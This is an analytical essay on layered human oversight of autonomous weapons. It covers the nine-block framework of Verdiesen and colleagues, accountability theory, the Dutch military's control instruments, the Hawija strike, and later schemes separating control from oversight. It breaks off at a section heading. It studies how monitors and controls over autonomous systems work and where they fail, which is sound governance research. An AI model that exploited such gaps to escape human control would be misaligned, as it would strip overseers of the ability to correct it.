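# Technical, socio-technical and governance layers in the human oversight of autonomous systems

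## Why oversight was divided into layers

Human oversight of an autonomous system means watching, questioning and correcting both a machine that acts without step-by-step direction and the people who run it. Some authors divide this work into layers. The technical layer covers the machine, including its inputs, internal feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer covers the people who operate the machine or work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that authorise, supervise and review its use. The best-developed scheme is the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum designed for autonomous weapons. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. The framework divides each layer into three phases (before, during and after use), which gives a grid of nine blocks.

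The division into layers came out of a debate about who is accountable for a mistake. Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon into an area where it expects enemy vehicles. Engineers have tested the weapon, and commanders have set the criteria for a target in advance. The weapon malfunctions and destroys a civilian lorry. The operator can tell investigators when she launched it and on whose orders, but not why it chose the lorry. This hypothetical example follows a scenario that *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, gave as the chief worry behind calls for human control. In that scenario, the weapon complies with the laws of war as long as it works, but a failure sends it to the wrong target, which no person chose.

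Many people are closely connected to the error, including the operator, her commander, the engineers and the officials who bought the weapon. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) examined two legal routes to responsibility. In theory, a state can be responsible for a breach of international humanitarian law, which limits conduct in war, whichever of its agents committed it. Criminal liability also requires that an individual meant to attack protected people, or knew that the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. An operator whose weapon malfunctioned did neither, and lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The state is therefore more likely to be held responsible, though it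 can be hard to establish that an unintended strike was a breach. Neither route explains why the error happened, and without an explanation a court or a parliament has little to judge.

### Accountability as a relationship

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage. Politicians mostly use the word as praise, and writers have stretched it to cover transparency, fairness and even courteous service.

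Each element excludes something that people often take for accountability. An army that publishes a statement about the lorry has been transparent, but no specific person or body can question it. An army that consults villagers before an operation lets them take part in a decision, which is also good but differs from accountability because they are not judging past conduct. Scholars have argued most about the last element, consequences. Some consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. Bovens sided with those who require a possible sanction, since without one the actor only provides information. He still preferred the milder word "consequences", because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone, and because forums also approve and reward. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, parliament can press a minister about waste that an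 audit office has exposed.

Accountability also differs from blame. The operator may have to account for the launch even if she did nothing wrong, and the forum that hears her may clear her.

Control is broader than accountability. It means having power over someone, and a superior can exercise it through orders, money or regulations without anyone having to explain their conduct. An order that confines a weapon to one valley is a form of control, while accountability involves something like a hearing at which the operator explains why she launched it there. Bovens counts the hearing as a form of control too, because people who expect one adjust their conduct beforehand and because a forum's verdict can change the rules for the next occasion. But most instruments of control involve no hearing, so they don't provide accountability. Bovens was arguing against political scientists such as Arthur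 Lupia, who treats an agent as accountable whenever the principal (the party that delegated the task) can control that agent. On Lupia's definition, an army with tight enough orders would already have accountability, even if no one ever questioned the operator. The distinction matters to designers because a long list of control instruments can look complete without including any forum.

Forums face their own difficulty, known as the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens lists four ways to proceed. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, or it can start with the highest official and work down the chain of command. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which he thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual by his or her own contribution, which he finds morally the most adequate. This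 last approach is hard to apply to the lorry strike, because the forum must reconstruct what the engineers, the commander and the operator each did to bring it about, and the step it most needs to reconstruct took place inside the machine.

### Three accountability gaps

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum divide the concern about accountability into three possible gaps, one for each layer. The main reason for having layers is that each gap needs a different remedy.

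The technical accountability gap arises when a system's design prevents anyone from retrieving information about its decisions, so the operator cannot give a meaningful account of what she did with it. In the lorry case, the weapon kept no usable record of why it classified the vehicle as a target.

The socio-technical accountability gap arises when the information exists and an expert could interpret it, but the operator lacks the skill or knowledge to do so. She may also lack the motivation, if nobody is going to ask her about the machine's behaviour. The engineer M. L. Cummings argued in 2006 that operators of decision-support software who see the system as being in charge shift responsibility onto it, which weakens accountability. Operators can therefore fail to understand a machine partly because relying on it makes understanding seem unnecessary.

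The governance accountability gap exists where no institution presses operators, commanders or engineers to account for their actions, and it can remain even when the operator understands the machine perfectly well. According to the framework, such an institution would also protect people at the bottom from being blamed for decisions and omissions higher up. A forum that hears only the operator would not examine the official who skipped a test. The ethicist Udo Pesch, whose work the framework draws on, argues that engineers answer partly to the market, partly to the state and partly to science, and so have no clearly defined forum, while their codes of conduct are too weakly institutionalised to replace one.

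In Bovens's terms, the technical and socio-technical gaps prevent an actor from explaining its conduct, and the governance gap removes the forum that would hear the explanation. A data recorder will not help an operator who cannot read its data, training will not help if the machine stored nothing, and neither will help if nobody asks for an explanation. One gap can also hide another. For example, an army whose weapons keep no records will never find out whether its operators could have interpreted such records.

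The three gaps come from argument rather than from investigations of actual strikes, and it is uncertain how wide each would be in practice. On the technical gap, Bo and colleagues write that opaque AI and unpredictable behaviour make it harder to collect and assess information after an incident, but that digital logs and audits might make it easier to link a particular act to a particular person than it is with conventional arms. They consider the net effect poorly understood.

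### Meaningful human control and the lone operator

The usual proposal for preventing such gaps has been "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 first used the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It had no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre offered one of the first, with three components:

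- Operators make informed and conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that what they do is lawful.
- Design, testing and training are good enough to give the operators effective control.

They drew these components from campaigners' statements and from the weapons that armies already use. They regard a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. In a shorter piece on the website Just Security, they argued that a definition ruling out many long-accepted weapons would miss whatever is new about autonomy.

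The main complaint about this generality comes from those who proposed the layered framework. They object that the three components apply to weapons of any kind and describe only one controller and one device, leaving out the organisation around the operator, its norms and its supervision. They call this a narrow notion of meaningful human control. This is slightly unfair to the primer, since organisations do the testing and training, and Horowitz and Scharre count the targeting process as part of the weapon system. But the complaint holds for accountability, which matters most here. Horowitz and Scharre wanted commanders to know enough to remain legally accountable, but none of their three components provides for anyone to hold a commander to account.

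Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven had already proposed a broader notion of meaningful human control in 2018, drawing on philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility. It has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of them. Meaningful human control in this sense is control sufficient to keep humans morally responsible for what the system does, and it does not always require an operator to control the system directly.

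The lorry case could fail either test. Tracking fails if the commander's wish to spare civilians made no difference to the weapon's behaviour, for example because its sensors could not tell a civilian lorry from a military one. Tracing fails if no single person understood both the sensors and the stakes, for example because the engineers never considered what a mistake would mean and the commander did not understand the sensors.

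Neither condition mentions a forum, however, so a weapon could satisfy both without any institution ever asking questions about it. Santoni de Sio and others who developed the framework therefore argued that even the broad notion needs a governance layer, in which institutions examine and discuss the system's behaviour and check it against human values and norms.

In *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an outline of her doctoral project, Verdiesen (2019) argued that control in the strict sense is impossible over a machine that acts by itself, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. She turned to oversight as a different approach. In the later framework, oversight results when control mechanisms in all three layers work together, so it no longer replaces control. Authors distinguish control from oversight in different ways, and Verdiesen's own distinction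 changed between the two works.

### Where the layers and the phases came from

The three layers also correspond to three disciplines that use the word "control" differently. In engineering, control is a loop in which a device compares its output with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. In organisational studies, it is one agent's power over another's behaviour through rules, instructions and sanctions. In governance studies, it is the supervision of conduct by institutions. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum found each sense insufficient on its own. The engineering sense does not account for a human who must remain answerable, the organisational sense does not explicitly cover power over intelligent machines, and the governance sense lacks robust institutions, at least for engineers. They therefore combined the three as layers, adapting a model of cyberspace.

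That model comes from Jan van den Berg, a professor of cyber security at Delft. Van den Berg (2015) drew cyberspace as three rings in *Wat maakt cyber security anders dan informatiebeveiliging?* ("What makes cyber security different from information security?"), a two-page article in a Dutch magazine on national security. The inner ring is the technology. The middle, socio-technical ring contains what he calls cyber activities, in which people and technology interact, such as payments, searches and the remote operation of water and power supplies. The outer ring is governance, from which someone can and must steer the other two. He separated the inner two rings because information security had always concentrated on whether data stay available, exclusive and intact, which are qualities of the technical ring. He held that technology is nearly meaningless without a context of use, and that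 security should therefore protect the activities.

A later English version, *A Basic Set of Mental Models* (Van den Berg, 2020), uses the example of storage drives that may carry malicious software. A user can refuse to connect one, a computer can scan it before reading any data, and an organisation can set a rule about such drives and the consequences of breaking it. Each measure is a backup if the others fail. The layers in this model are places to put safeguards against a single risk, and the weapons framework inherited this use of layers.

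The framework does not transfer the rings to weapons exactly. It turns them into rows, with the machine's internal workings at the bottom and its outside environment at the top, and places the autonomous machine wholly in the technical layer. In 2020, Van den Berg allowed that intelligent services that make decisions may count as part of the socio-technical layer, alongside the people. A weapon that picks its own targets looks much more like such a service than like a network cable. A designer who places it in the technical layer should at least notice the choice, because it directs attention to the machine's inputs and outputs and away from its part in the crew's work.

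The phases match a scheme from the study of the European Union. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes had already divided human control of weapons into before, during and after hostilities in 2016, but the framework takes its account of the three kinds of control from Madalina Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence*. Her subject was EU agencies, which have their own legal status and carry out tasks delegated by the member states and EU institutions. Ex ante (proactive) control sets the boundaries of the delegated task in advance, for example in an agency's founding regulation. Ongoing control steers the agent while it carries out the task. Ex post control reviews the agent's conduct afterward, through annual reports, audits and parliamentary hearings, and is the only kind that counts as accountability.

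Her purpose was nearly the opposite of that in the weapons debate. People worried that the agencies were too independent, but she suspected that some were less independent than their statutes suggested. The European Commission has a single vote on most agency boards, but board members told her in interviews that it could block a proposal by warning against it in advance or withholding the money. She used the interviews only as a plausibility check. She argued that such ongoing control takes back the freedom the mandate granted, and that accountability then becomes less pressing because the agent had little to decide. The serious accountability deficit arises when an agent acts independently and answers to nobody.

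In the weapons debate, people fear losing ongoing control. The lorry example also raises a problem that EU agencies do not, because the machine that chose the target cannot appear before a forum. Engineers and operators can set limits for a machine and may be able to intervene while it runs, but only people can account for its actions afterwards. Authority is therefore delegated twice, from institution to operator and from operator to machine, and a scheme that divided oversight only into phases would blur the two delegations.

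The borrowing also altered one definition. The framework, which cites an earlier conference version of her paper, describes ongoing control as control that specifies the agent's goals but not the actions it takes to reach them. *Accountability, Control and Independence* uses that phrase to describe discretion, the freedom that ongoing control restricts. The framework does acknowledge that nobody controls the particular actions of a fully autonomous weapon in flight. But a designer who took its definition literally could enter "goals set before launch" as ongoing control, and so record a safeguard at the moment when the machine is free to choose its own means.

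## Filling in the nine blocks: the Dutch military case

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum filled in their grid three times. They first used academic literature to decide what each block should contain. Then they placed the control instruments of the Dutch armed forces in the blocks, and finally they asked which of those instruments would still work if the weapon were autonomous. Verdiesen repeated the exercise with small changes in her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which she wrote with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army.

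### What each block must contain

The version from the literature looks like this:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Ex ante supervision: forums exist, and it is clear who must account to whom | 2. Empty: the literature offered no process | 3. Ex post review: forums can demand an account and impose sanctions if it is unsatisfactory |
| Socio-technical | 4. Ex ante control: operators can set the right limits and know what the system can and cannot do | 5. Ongoing control: operators understand what the system is doing and can interact with it meaningfully | 6. Ex post control (accountability): operators can inspect and assess the system's behaviour and account for it |
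| Technical | 7. Input: the system can receive the right instructions, such as the boundaries of its area | 8. Feedback mechanism: the system reliably checks its output against its goals | 9. Output: people can verify and understand the output and the process behind it |

These entries are conditions that must hold for the system to remain under control. Verdiesen calls those in the bottom row technical, those in the middle row psychological and motivational, and those in the top row political and institutional. In the lorry case, an army would therefore satisfy block 4 only if the operator knew, before launching the weapon, that its sensors could mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. Running a training course would not be enough by itself.

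The description of block 8 refers to a check "during development", although the block belongs to the period of use. The most workable reading is that engineers verify the mechanism while they build the weapon, so that it keeps the weapon in line with the operator's goals during flight. Block 9 covers both the output and the process behind it. A photograph of the wreck is enough to verify the output, but the process includes the reason the weapon classified the lorry as a target, which nobody could retrieve.

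### How the blocks depend on one another

Each block needs information from others. In the technical row, a system without suitable input (block 7) has nothing to check its behaviour against (block 8), and its output (block 9) is worse. In the last column, an operator needs the output from block 9 to give an account in block 6, and the forum in block 3 needs that account to reach a judgement. The lorry strike would not meet the requirements of this column, because the weapon kept no usable record for the operator to use.

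Block 1 affects all the others, including the output in block 9. If no institution has settled in advance who must account to whom, engineers have little reason to build a recorder and operators little reason to learn to read it.

The empty block 2 causes problems in a different way, which Verdiesen derives by reasoning. If no institution supervises the weapon while it is in use, she argues, the operators' ongoing control (block 5) may deteriorate. Afterwards, no institution can confirm from its own observation that the conduct reported in block 6 took place. The review in block 3 could then depend on an account from the people whose conduct it is meant to judge.

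### The Dutch instruments

In the second round, every block has an entry:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Mission mandate | 2. Targeting process | 3. Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | 4. Rules of engagement | 5. Forward air control | 6. After-action report |
| Technical | 7. Weapon control status | 8. In-flight feedback, for some weapons | 9. Battle damage assessment |

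Before a mission, the United Nations or NATO issues a mandate that results from political negotiation. It describes the mission's tasks but contains nothing specific about weapons. The rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when and how they may use force, follow from the mandate. Commanders also settle who commands whom and which area each unit is responsible for. The rules of engagement determine the options for the weapon control status, which is set after deliberation and fixes how tightly commanders control a particular weapon. In this column, each instrument sets limits for the one below it.

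During the mission, the armed forces run a targeting process, a repeating cycle that connects the aims of the campaign to particular attacks. It has six phases:

1. The commander's intent, objectives and guidance
2. Development of targets
3. Analysis of capabilities
4. The commander's decision, with the planning and assignment of forces
5. Mission planning and execution
6. Assessment

For a single attack, a forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets, can apply different levels of control to a weapon's release. The content of block 8 depends on the weapon. Some guided missiles have a feedback loop, but Verdiesen writes that most weapons are fire-and-forget systems, which have no such loop after launch.

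A battle damage assessment establishes whether an attack had the intended effect and what collateral damage it caused. The assessment feeds into the after-action report, which Dutch forces file after every use of a weapon and send through the military police to the Public Prosecution Office. When the mission ends, the government evaluates it for parliament and publishes the evaluation online, including the rules of engagement and the number of times the forces used weapons. A second review follows five years later only if the government asks for one.

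Verdiesen concludes that the military has a control mechanism in every block. Every block does have an entry, but several entries fall short of the conditions in the first table. The mandate does not set up a forum and contains nothing about weapons. By her own description, block 8 is empty for most weapons. The five-year review in block 3 happens only if the government whose mission it covers requests it. The battle damage assessment covers a weapon's output but not the process behind it, though this matters little for an ordinary bomb, which makes no choices.

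The list also leaves out some strong instruments. The prosecutors who receive the after-action reports and the military courts that try soldiers for breaking military law could both act as forums, but neither appears in block 3. The thesis offers the instruments as examples, so the omissions aren't errors. But someone who copied the grid unchanged would overestimate Dutch oversight during a mission and underestimate it afterwards.

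### When the links fail: Hawija

The thesis presents most of the links between these instruments as facts, except the link from block 6 to block 3, where Verdiesen writes that the post-mission review "should" use the after-action reports. A 2015 strike shows why her caution was justified. Dutch aircraft in the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a target in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The strike killed at least 70 civilians according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), and at least 85 according to *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, an article by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The weapons were conventional, so the case tests the Dutch instruments without the complication of autonomy.

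The first weak point lay between the battle damage and the after-action report. The commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, concluded that the report was incomplete about civilian casualties. The commission later examined a recording made in daylight and clear weather, which showed that the strike had destroyed the whole industrial zone, well beyond the complex that held the target, and part of the nearest residential district. Before the commission reopened its investigation, the Dutch Ministry of Defence had ordered a separate inquiry into what had happened to the footage since it was recorded, partly to reconstruct what information the detachment commander had when he wrote his report. Evidence of the output can therefore exist without anyone being sure that it reached the person who had to account for it.

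The next weak point was how the military's account reached parliament. PAX reports that the commission criticised the cabinet for giving the House of Representatives incorrect information for years. Some of it concerned block 5. According to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the minister had told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission if there were concerns about the risks. The commission found that the weapons were deployed remotely and that the pilot had no say. A grid filled in from the minister's statement would therefore have included a human check during the attack that did not exist.

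The mission also fits the first block awkwardly. Verdiesen names the UN and NATO as the sources of mandates, but an American-led coalition ran this mission. A designer would have to find the documents that served as its mandate before filling in block 1.

### Executive autonomy and the gap in block 5

For the third round, Verdiesen needed to say what autonomy changes, so she used Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of autonomy as a three-term relation, in which *x* is autonomous about *μ* with respect to *y*. A drone (*x*) can be autonomous about its route (*μ*) with respect to the operator (*y*) who gave it a destination. On this definition, calling a machine autonomous makes little sense without adding what it decides and whose decision it replaces.

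Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish three kinds of autonomy. A system with executive autonomy chooses its means, while someone else chooses its goals. A system with goal autonomy sets its own goals, and one with social autonomy can carry out its goals without other agents. Verdiesen argues that even a fully autonomous weapon has executive autonomy at most. She uses a definition from two Dutch advisory bodies, in which people decide to deploy the weapon knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched, and the weapon then selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria. People still set the criteria, decide to launch and limit where the weapon operates.

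Most of the grid then stays as it was. Before launch, people set the weapon's input under the rules of engagement and within the mandate. During the attack, the weapon runs the feedback loop itself. After the strike, people can still assess the damage, file a report and review the mission. Verdiesen's example is the heat-seeking missile. This is confusing because many heat-seeking missiles are fire-and-forget weapons, which she had described as having no feedback loop. Her point makes sense if the earlier remark was about loops that pass through a person, in which case autonomy moves the loop into the machine.

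Block 5, ongoing control over the weapon's actions, is empty by definition for a fully autonomous weapon. Such control requires the operator to influence how the weapon reaches its goal, but executive autonomy means that the weapon determines this independently of the operator. Better training or clearer displays cannot fill the block, although a designer could fill it by building a less autonomous weapon. Verdiesen leaves the question open for partially autonomous weapons, which can respond to an operator. She doubts that people can supervise these weapons effectively at their operating speed, and adds that the answer depends partly on whether the controls before and after use give operators the skill and motivation to try.

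She marks the block empty because nobody controls the weapon's specific actions. This standard is stricter than the framework's definition of ongoing control, which goals set before launch would satisfy. It is also more useful, because those goals already belong in blocks 4 and 7.

The forward air controller in block 5 controls the release of the weapon, and usually nothing after it. Nobody can steer an ordinary bomb after release either, but that is less alarming because a person has already picked the target, so little remains to decide. An autonomous weapon picks its target after release. A designer can find the gap in human control by asking when a person or machine makes the last decision about what to hit, and whether a person can still intervene at that moment.

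The argument also depends on what counts as a "means". If the goal is to destroy enemy vehicles in a valley, choosing a particular lorry is a means to that goal. If the goal is to destroy one identified lorry, the weapon has no such choice. How much a machine with executive autonomy decides therefore depends on how broadly people phrase its goal. An army could give a weapon a very general goal and still truthfully say that humans had set it.

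Verdiesen finds two gaps in the autonomous version of the grid, at blocks 2 and 5, and connects them with the governance and socio-technical accountability gaps. She does not mark the technical accountability gap, in which nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions. It belongs in block 9, where the battle damage assessment remains the only entry. That assessment would show that a lorry was destroyed, but not why the weapon chose it. The first table requires people to understand the process behind the output, so block 9 is only partly filled if an autonomous weapon has no decision log.

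### Block 2: filled or independent?

In the version from the literature, block 2 is empty because the search found no process for institutional oversight during use. In the military version, Verdiesen writes that the targeting process "fills the void". In the autonomous version, the block is empty again because no independent mechanism monitors what the weapon does. In her chapter on future work, she writes that the targeting process governs the use of a weapon during deployment, but that an oversight mechanism in block 2 "seems to be missing".

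These judgements rest on two different tests: whether any institutional process operates during use, and whether a body outside the armed forces is watching. Verdiesen reports that no independent institution monitors the targeting process. She compares soldiers to the engineers in Pesch's argument, because both lack an outside institution that calls on them to reflect on their values while they work. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards.

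Neither test gives the result in her grids when it is applied to both kinds of weapon. If any process is enough, block 2 is filled for both, because an army would still use the targeting process to decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon. She prefers the advisory bodies' definition partly because it connects the weapon to that process. If the process must be independent, block 2 was already empty for conventional weapons. Either way, autonomy does not create the gap in block 2, although the thesis introduces it as one of two that arise with autonomy. An army that blamed the gap on autonomy might see no reason to change how it oversees its piloted aircraft.

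A better argument for the paper's result would concern what the targeting process decides. With a conventional weapon, the process selects targets, but with an autonomous one it approves a type of target, an area and a period, and leaves the selection to the machine. It then governs less of what happens, though it is just as independent as before. On this view, autonomy weakens the block but does not empty it. Verdiesen does not make this argument, and it would lead to a different remedy, such as narrower target criteria instead of an outside observer.

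The targeting process is also hard to place because the grid mixes two time scales. The time axis refers to the deployment of a weapon, but the mandate and the post-mission review belong to the mission as a whole. Targeting happens during use on the mission's time scale, but for a single weapon, most targeting phases are over before launch and the assessment comes after impact. An earlier version of the Dutch list placed targeting in both block 2 and block 4, and the thesis removed it from block 4. This makes the grid neater, but the earlier version was arguably more accurate for a single weapon.

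Hawija is an example of a block 2 that is filled but dependent. The Dutch made their own decision within the coalition's process, but Dutch News reports that they approved the strike after a US investigation had advised them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The commission's main conclusion was that intelligence was lacking and risks were taken knowingly. An independent body examined the decision only years later, a task that belongs to block 3. An outside observer during the operation might not have caught the problem, since the observer might have received the same intelligence. Supervision of a running system covers what such an observer could do and how quickly.

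### The broken link from review to mandate

The grid also lacks a link between two filled blocks, as the findings of a post-mission review (block 3) often do not feed into the next mission mandate (block 1). Verdiesen suggests that this is because the UN or NATO drafts the mandate, while the review is national, and it is difficult to put one country's perspective into a multilateral document. The feedback loop closes more often in the lower layers, because the military controls both ends. For instance, after-action reports can lead to new rules of engagement, which can change the procedures for forward air control. She recommends closing the loop in the governance layer as well.

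The short conference abstract *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022) still listed the loop as future work. The thesis proposes closing it with a five-part checklist that Gigler and colleagues developed from feedback practices at the World Bank. The checklist covers the purpose of the feedback, the people who give it and act on it, the process, the tools and the surrounding environment.

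Verdiesen tests the checklist on an invented example in which an autonomous weapon protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. The weapon detects three people behind a rock, identifies them by facial recognition as armed members of an opposing group, and fires. Its criterion for identification was 99 per cent confidence. The after-action review shows that it identified two of the people with 100 per cent confidence and the third with only 97 per cent. The average is 99 per cent, so the weapon met its criterion. An outside auditing committee finds that the requirement used the group's average when it should have applied to each person.

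The correction goes into the technical requirements, and a weapon review committee assesses the modified weapon before its next deployment. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews for new weapons. At least nine countries, including the Netherlands, have a review procedure, but their procedures differ, and they mostly review weapons when they develop or buy them. Verdiesen wants an international standard and more frequent reviews for autonomous weapons.

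The example works only because the weapon stored a separate confidence score for each person. An ordinary battle damage assessment would not contain these scores, so the feedback loop needs more information in block 9 than the Dutch instruments provide.

The proposal also bypasses the broken link instead of repairing it. In the example, the lesson reaches the weapon's input (block 7) through national bodies, and the people who draft the next UN or NATO mandate may never hear of it. This is sensible for a faulty threshold, which nobody would look for in a mandate, but other lessons depend on the coalition partners. Just Security describes the errors found by the Hawija commission as lessons for the coalition's set-up as well as for the Dutch government, particularly on intelligence. In March 2025, about ten years after the strike, the Dutch cabinet responded with detailed commitments on reducing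 civilian harm. These can change national policy, but the Netherlands cannot rewrite a coalition's arrangements on its own.

### A procedure to copy

The method behind the Dutch grid is simple enough to use for other systems, although Verdiesen has applied it only to aerial weapons and has not formally validated it. It has four steps, and the problems above suggest precautions for each.

1. List the instruments. Collect everything that limits, monitors or reviews the use of the system, and write down who operates each instrument. It is safer to work from actual rules, reports and logs than from the grid, because an empty cell invites people to invent something to put in it. Official descriptions also need checking with the people who do the work, as the minister's statement about the Hawija pilot shows.
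2. Place them in the blocks. Decide first whether "during use" means the whole operation or a single use of the machine, and keep to that choice. If an instrument covers several phases, as targeting does, split it. Compare each entry with the condition for its block, and record whether it meets the condition fully, partly or not at all.
3. Draw the links. For each one, name what passes between the two blocks, who sends it, who receives it, and whether they are obliged to. A link that people describe with the word "should" may not exist in practice.
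4. Mark the gaps. These include empty blocks, entries that do not meet their condition, and links that carry nothing. Write down the test before applying it, particularly for block 2, where the presence of a process and its independence need separate marks.

To see what autonomy changes, a designer can then repeat steps 2 to 4 for the autonomous version of the system, using the same tests. For the weapon that hit the lorry, the forward air controller would drop out of block 5, and block 9 would change from adequate to partly filled because the weapon would make a choice that the damage assessment does not explain. Block 2 would still have its targeting process but no independent observer.

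## Choosing which layers and phases to use

The four-step procedure assumes a grid of three layers and three phases. Other authors have divided the same material differently, and each division makes some faults easy to find and others easy to miss. When an instrument does not fit into one block, as happened with the Dutch targeting process, the grid may be the wrong one for the system.

### Division by time alone

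The simplest alternative keeps the phases and drops the layers. Roff and Moyes did this in 2016, using the phases before, during and after hostilities. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a 2024 article by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo on human control of AI systems borrows the phases of the weapons framework but not its layers. The 2024 article compares two ways of working with a system in use: supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors the machine, and teaming, in which the two work as partners.

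Dividing oversight by time makes it easy to see whether anyone can still prevent a harm. For the weapon that hit the lorry, the "before" column lists the engineers' tests and the commanders' target criteria, the "during" column lists no human action, and the "after" column lists the investigation. People could therefore have prevented the harm only before launch.

Manheim and Homewood object that dividing oversight only by time leaves out the distinction between governance, socio-technical and engineering layers, which they consider essential for telling oversight from control. The lorry case supports their objection. The operator cannot explain the strike, so a designer would record a failure in the "after" column. But that entry does not show which of the three accountability gaps caused the failure, so the designer would not know whether to call an engineer, an instructor or a minister.

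The objection may be slightly unfair to Tsamados and colleagues, since a study of operational control has less need of a governance layer. Manheim and Homewood answer that people often cannot supervise a system in real time, and an account limited to control offers no help in those cases.

Roff and Moyes's phases follow a whole conflict, so they raise the same problem of time scales as the Dutch grid. An army that sets a weapon's target criteria in the third month of a war does so "during" hostilities but "before" use. Manheim and Homewood adapt the phases to AI in general by tying them to kinds of decision. "Before" covers design decisions, "during" covers operational decisions, and "after" covers the review of past actions, even if the system is still running.

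Dividing oversight by phase alone is enough for a small system with a single owner, because one person is responsible for nearly every layer. For example, a farmer might program a survey drone, fly it over her own fields and check the pictures afterwards.

Another common scheme ranks systems by level of autonomy, meaning how much the machine decides without a person. Tsamados and colleagues agree with critics who say that these levels neglect the operator's situational awareness, changes in context, and trust. Manheim and Homewood trace these weaknesses to a misreading of the military strategist John Boyd, who described action as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Autonomy scales classify systems by whether a person is inside or outside the loop when the machine decides and acts. They give little weight to orienting, the step in which the person makes sense of what she sees.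 A system whose operator has a working abort button therefore scores well on such a scale even if she doesn't know that civilians have started using the road.

### Separating control from oversight

Manheim and Homewood instead sort the nine blocks into two groups. They start from research on company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found that some writers use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan concluded that control combines observation with the capacity to act directly, while oversight relies on indirect observation and may or may not lead to an intervention.

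From this, Manheim and Homewood derive a narrower definition of control. It has to be operational, which means that it belongs to the technical or socio-technical layer, and it has to work before or during use. Oversight is anything that happens after the fact or belongs to governance. They use "supervision" as the collective name for both. Applied to the grid, the definitions give this result:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
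|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Oversight | 2. Oversight | 3. Oversight |
| Socio-technical | 4. Control | 5. Control | 6. Oversight |
| Technical | 7. Control | 8. Control | 9. Oversight |

The two schemes classify one mechanism from the military case the same way and another differently. If engineers program a weapon so that it cannot attack outside one valley, the nine-block model treats that limit as an input in block 7, and Manheim and Homewood also count programmed limits as technical control. The after-action report sits in block 6, which Verdiesen and her co-authors label "ex post control", but Manheim and Homewood classify such reports and reviews as oversight because they detect a failure that has already happened.

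Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control matters when someone counts safeguards. An army could list three controls for a weapon when two of them are reports. The distinction also helps identify alarms that trigger no control, since they argue that oversight can prevent harm only by triggering one. A monitor that flags an unusual target, such as a lorry carrying people, cannot protect them unless a person or mechanism can still stop the attack.

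Designers using the scheme must also ask whether control is possible at all. Control without a person watching requires engineers to specify the system and every relevant scenario in advance. They can do this for a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for human supervision anyway, but not for a machine whose surroundings keep changing. Oversight requires at least that someone can detect the failure, so an audit of logs achieves nothing if the auditors cannot work out from them what went wrong.

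Some mechanisms are hard to classify. A mission mandate sets limits on soldiers before they act, and Busuioc would call it ex ante control, but the new scheme counts it as oversight because it belongs to governance. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, happens before use and often deals with the machine itself, so the table above would classify it as control. Manheim and Homewood call it preventive oversight because, they argue, the testers only find the problem and a control has to fix it. They also call it active oversight when a person monitors a running system and steps in, although this looks very much like block 5. The table is therefore a first guess, and a designer still has to consider what each mechanism does.

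Whether a measure counts as oversight or control also depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a human inspector rejects faulty products from an automated production line. If the line alone is the system, the inspector oversees it from outside and corrects its mistakes, but if the line and the inspector form one socio-technical system, the inspection is a control. Similarly, a battle damage assessment comes too late for the first lorry, but it helps control the next strike if the army has to complete it before launching another weapon.

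This division is most useful when harm is fast or irreversible, because it separates measures that can stop the harm from those that can only record it. It is less useful for working out who must answer to whom, because it gives the same label to a parliament's review in block 3 and an operator's report in block 6, although the review is a forum and the report is an account owed to it. Manheim and Homewood themselves say that accountability goes beyond oversight and control, though oversight can make it possible.

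### A task layer and an oversight layer

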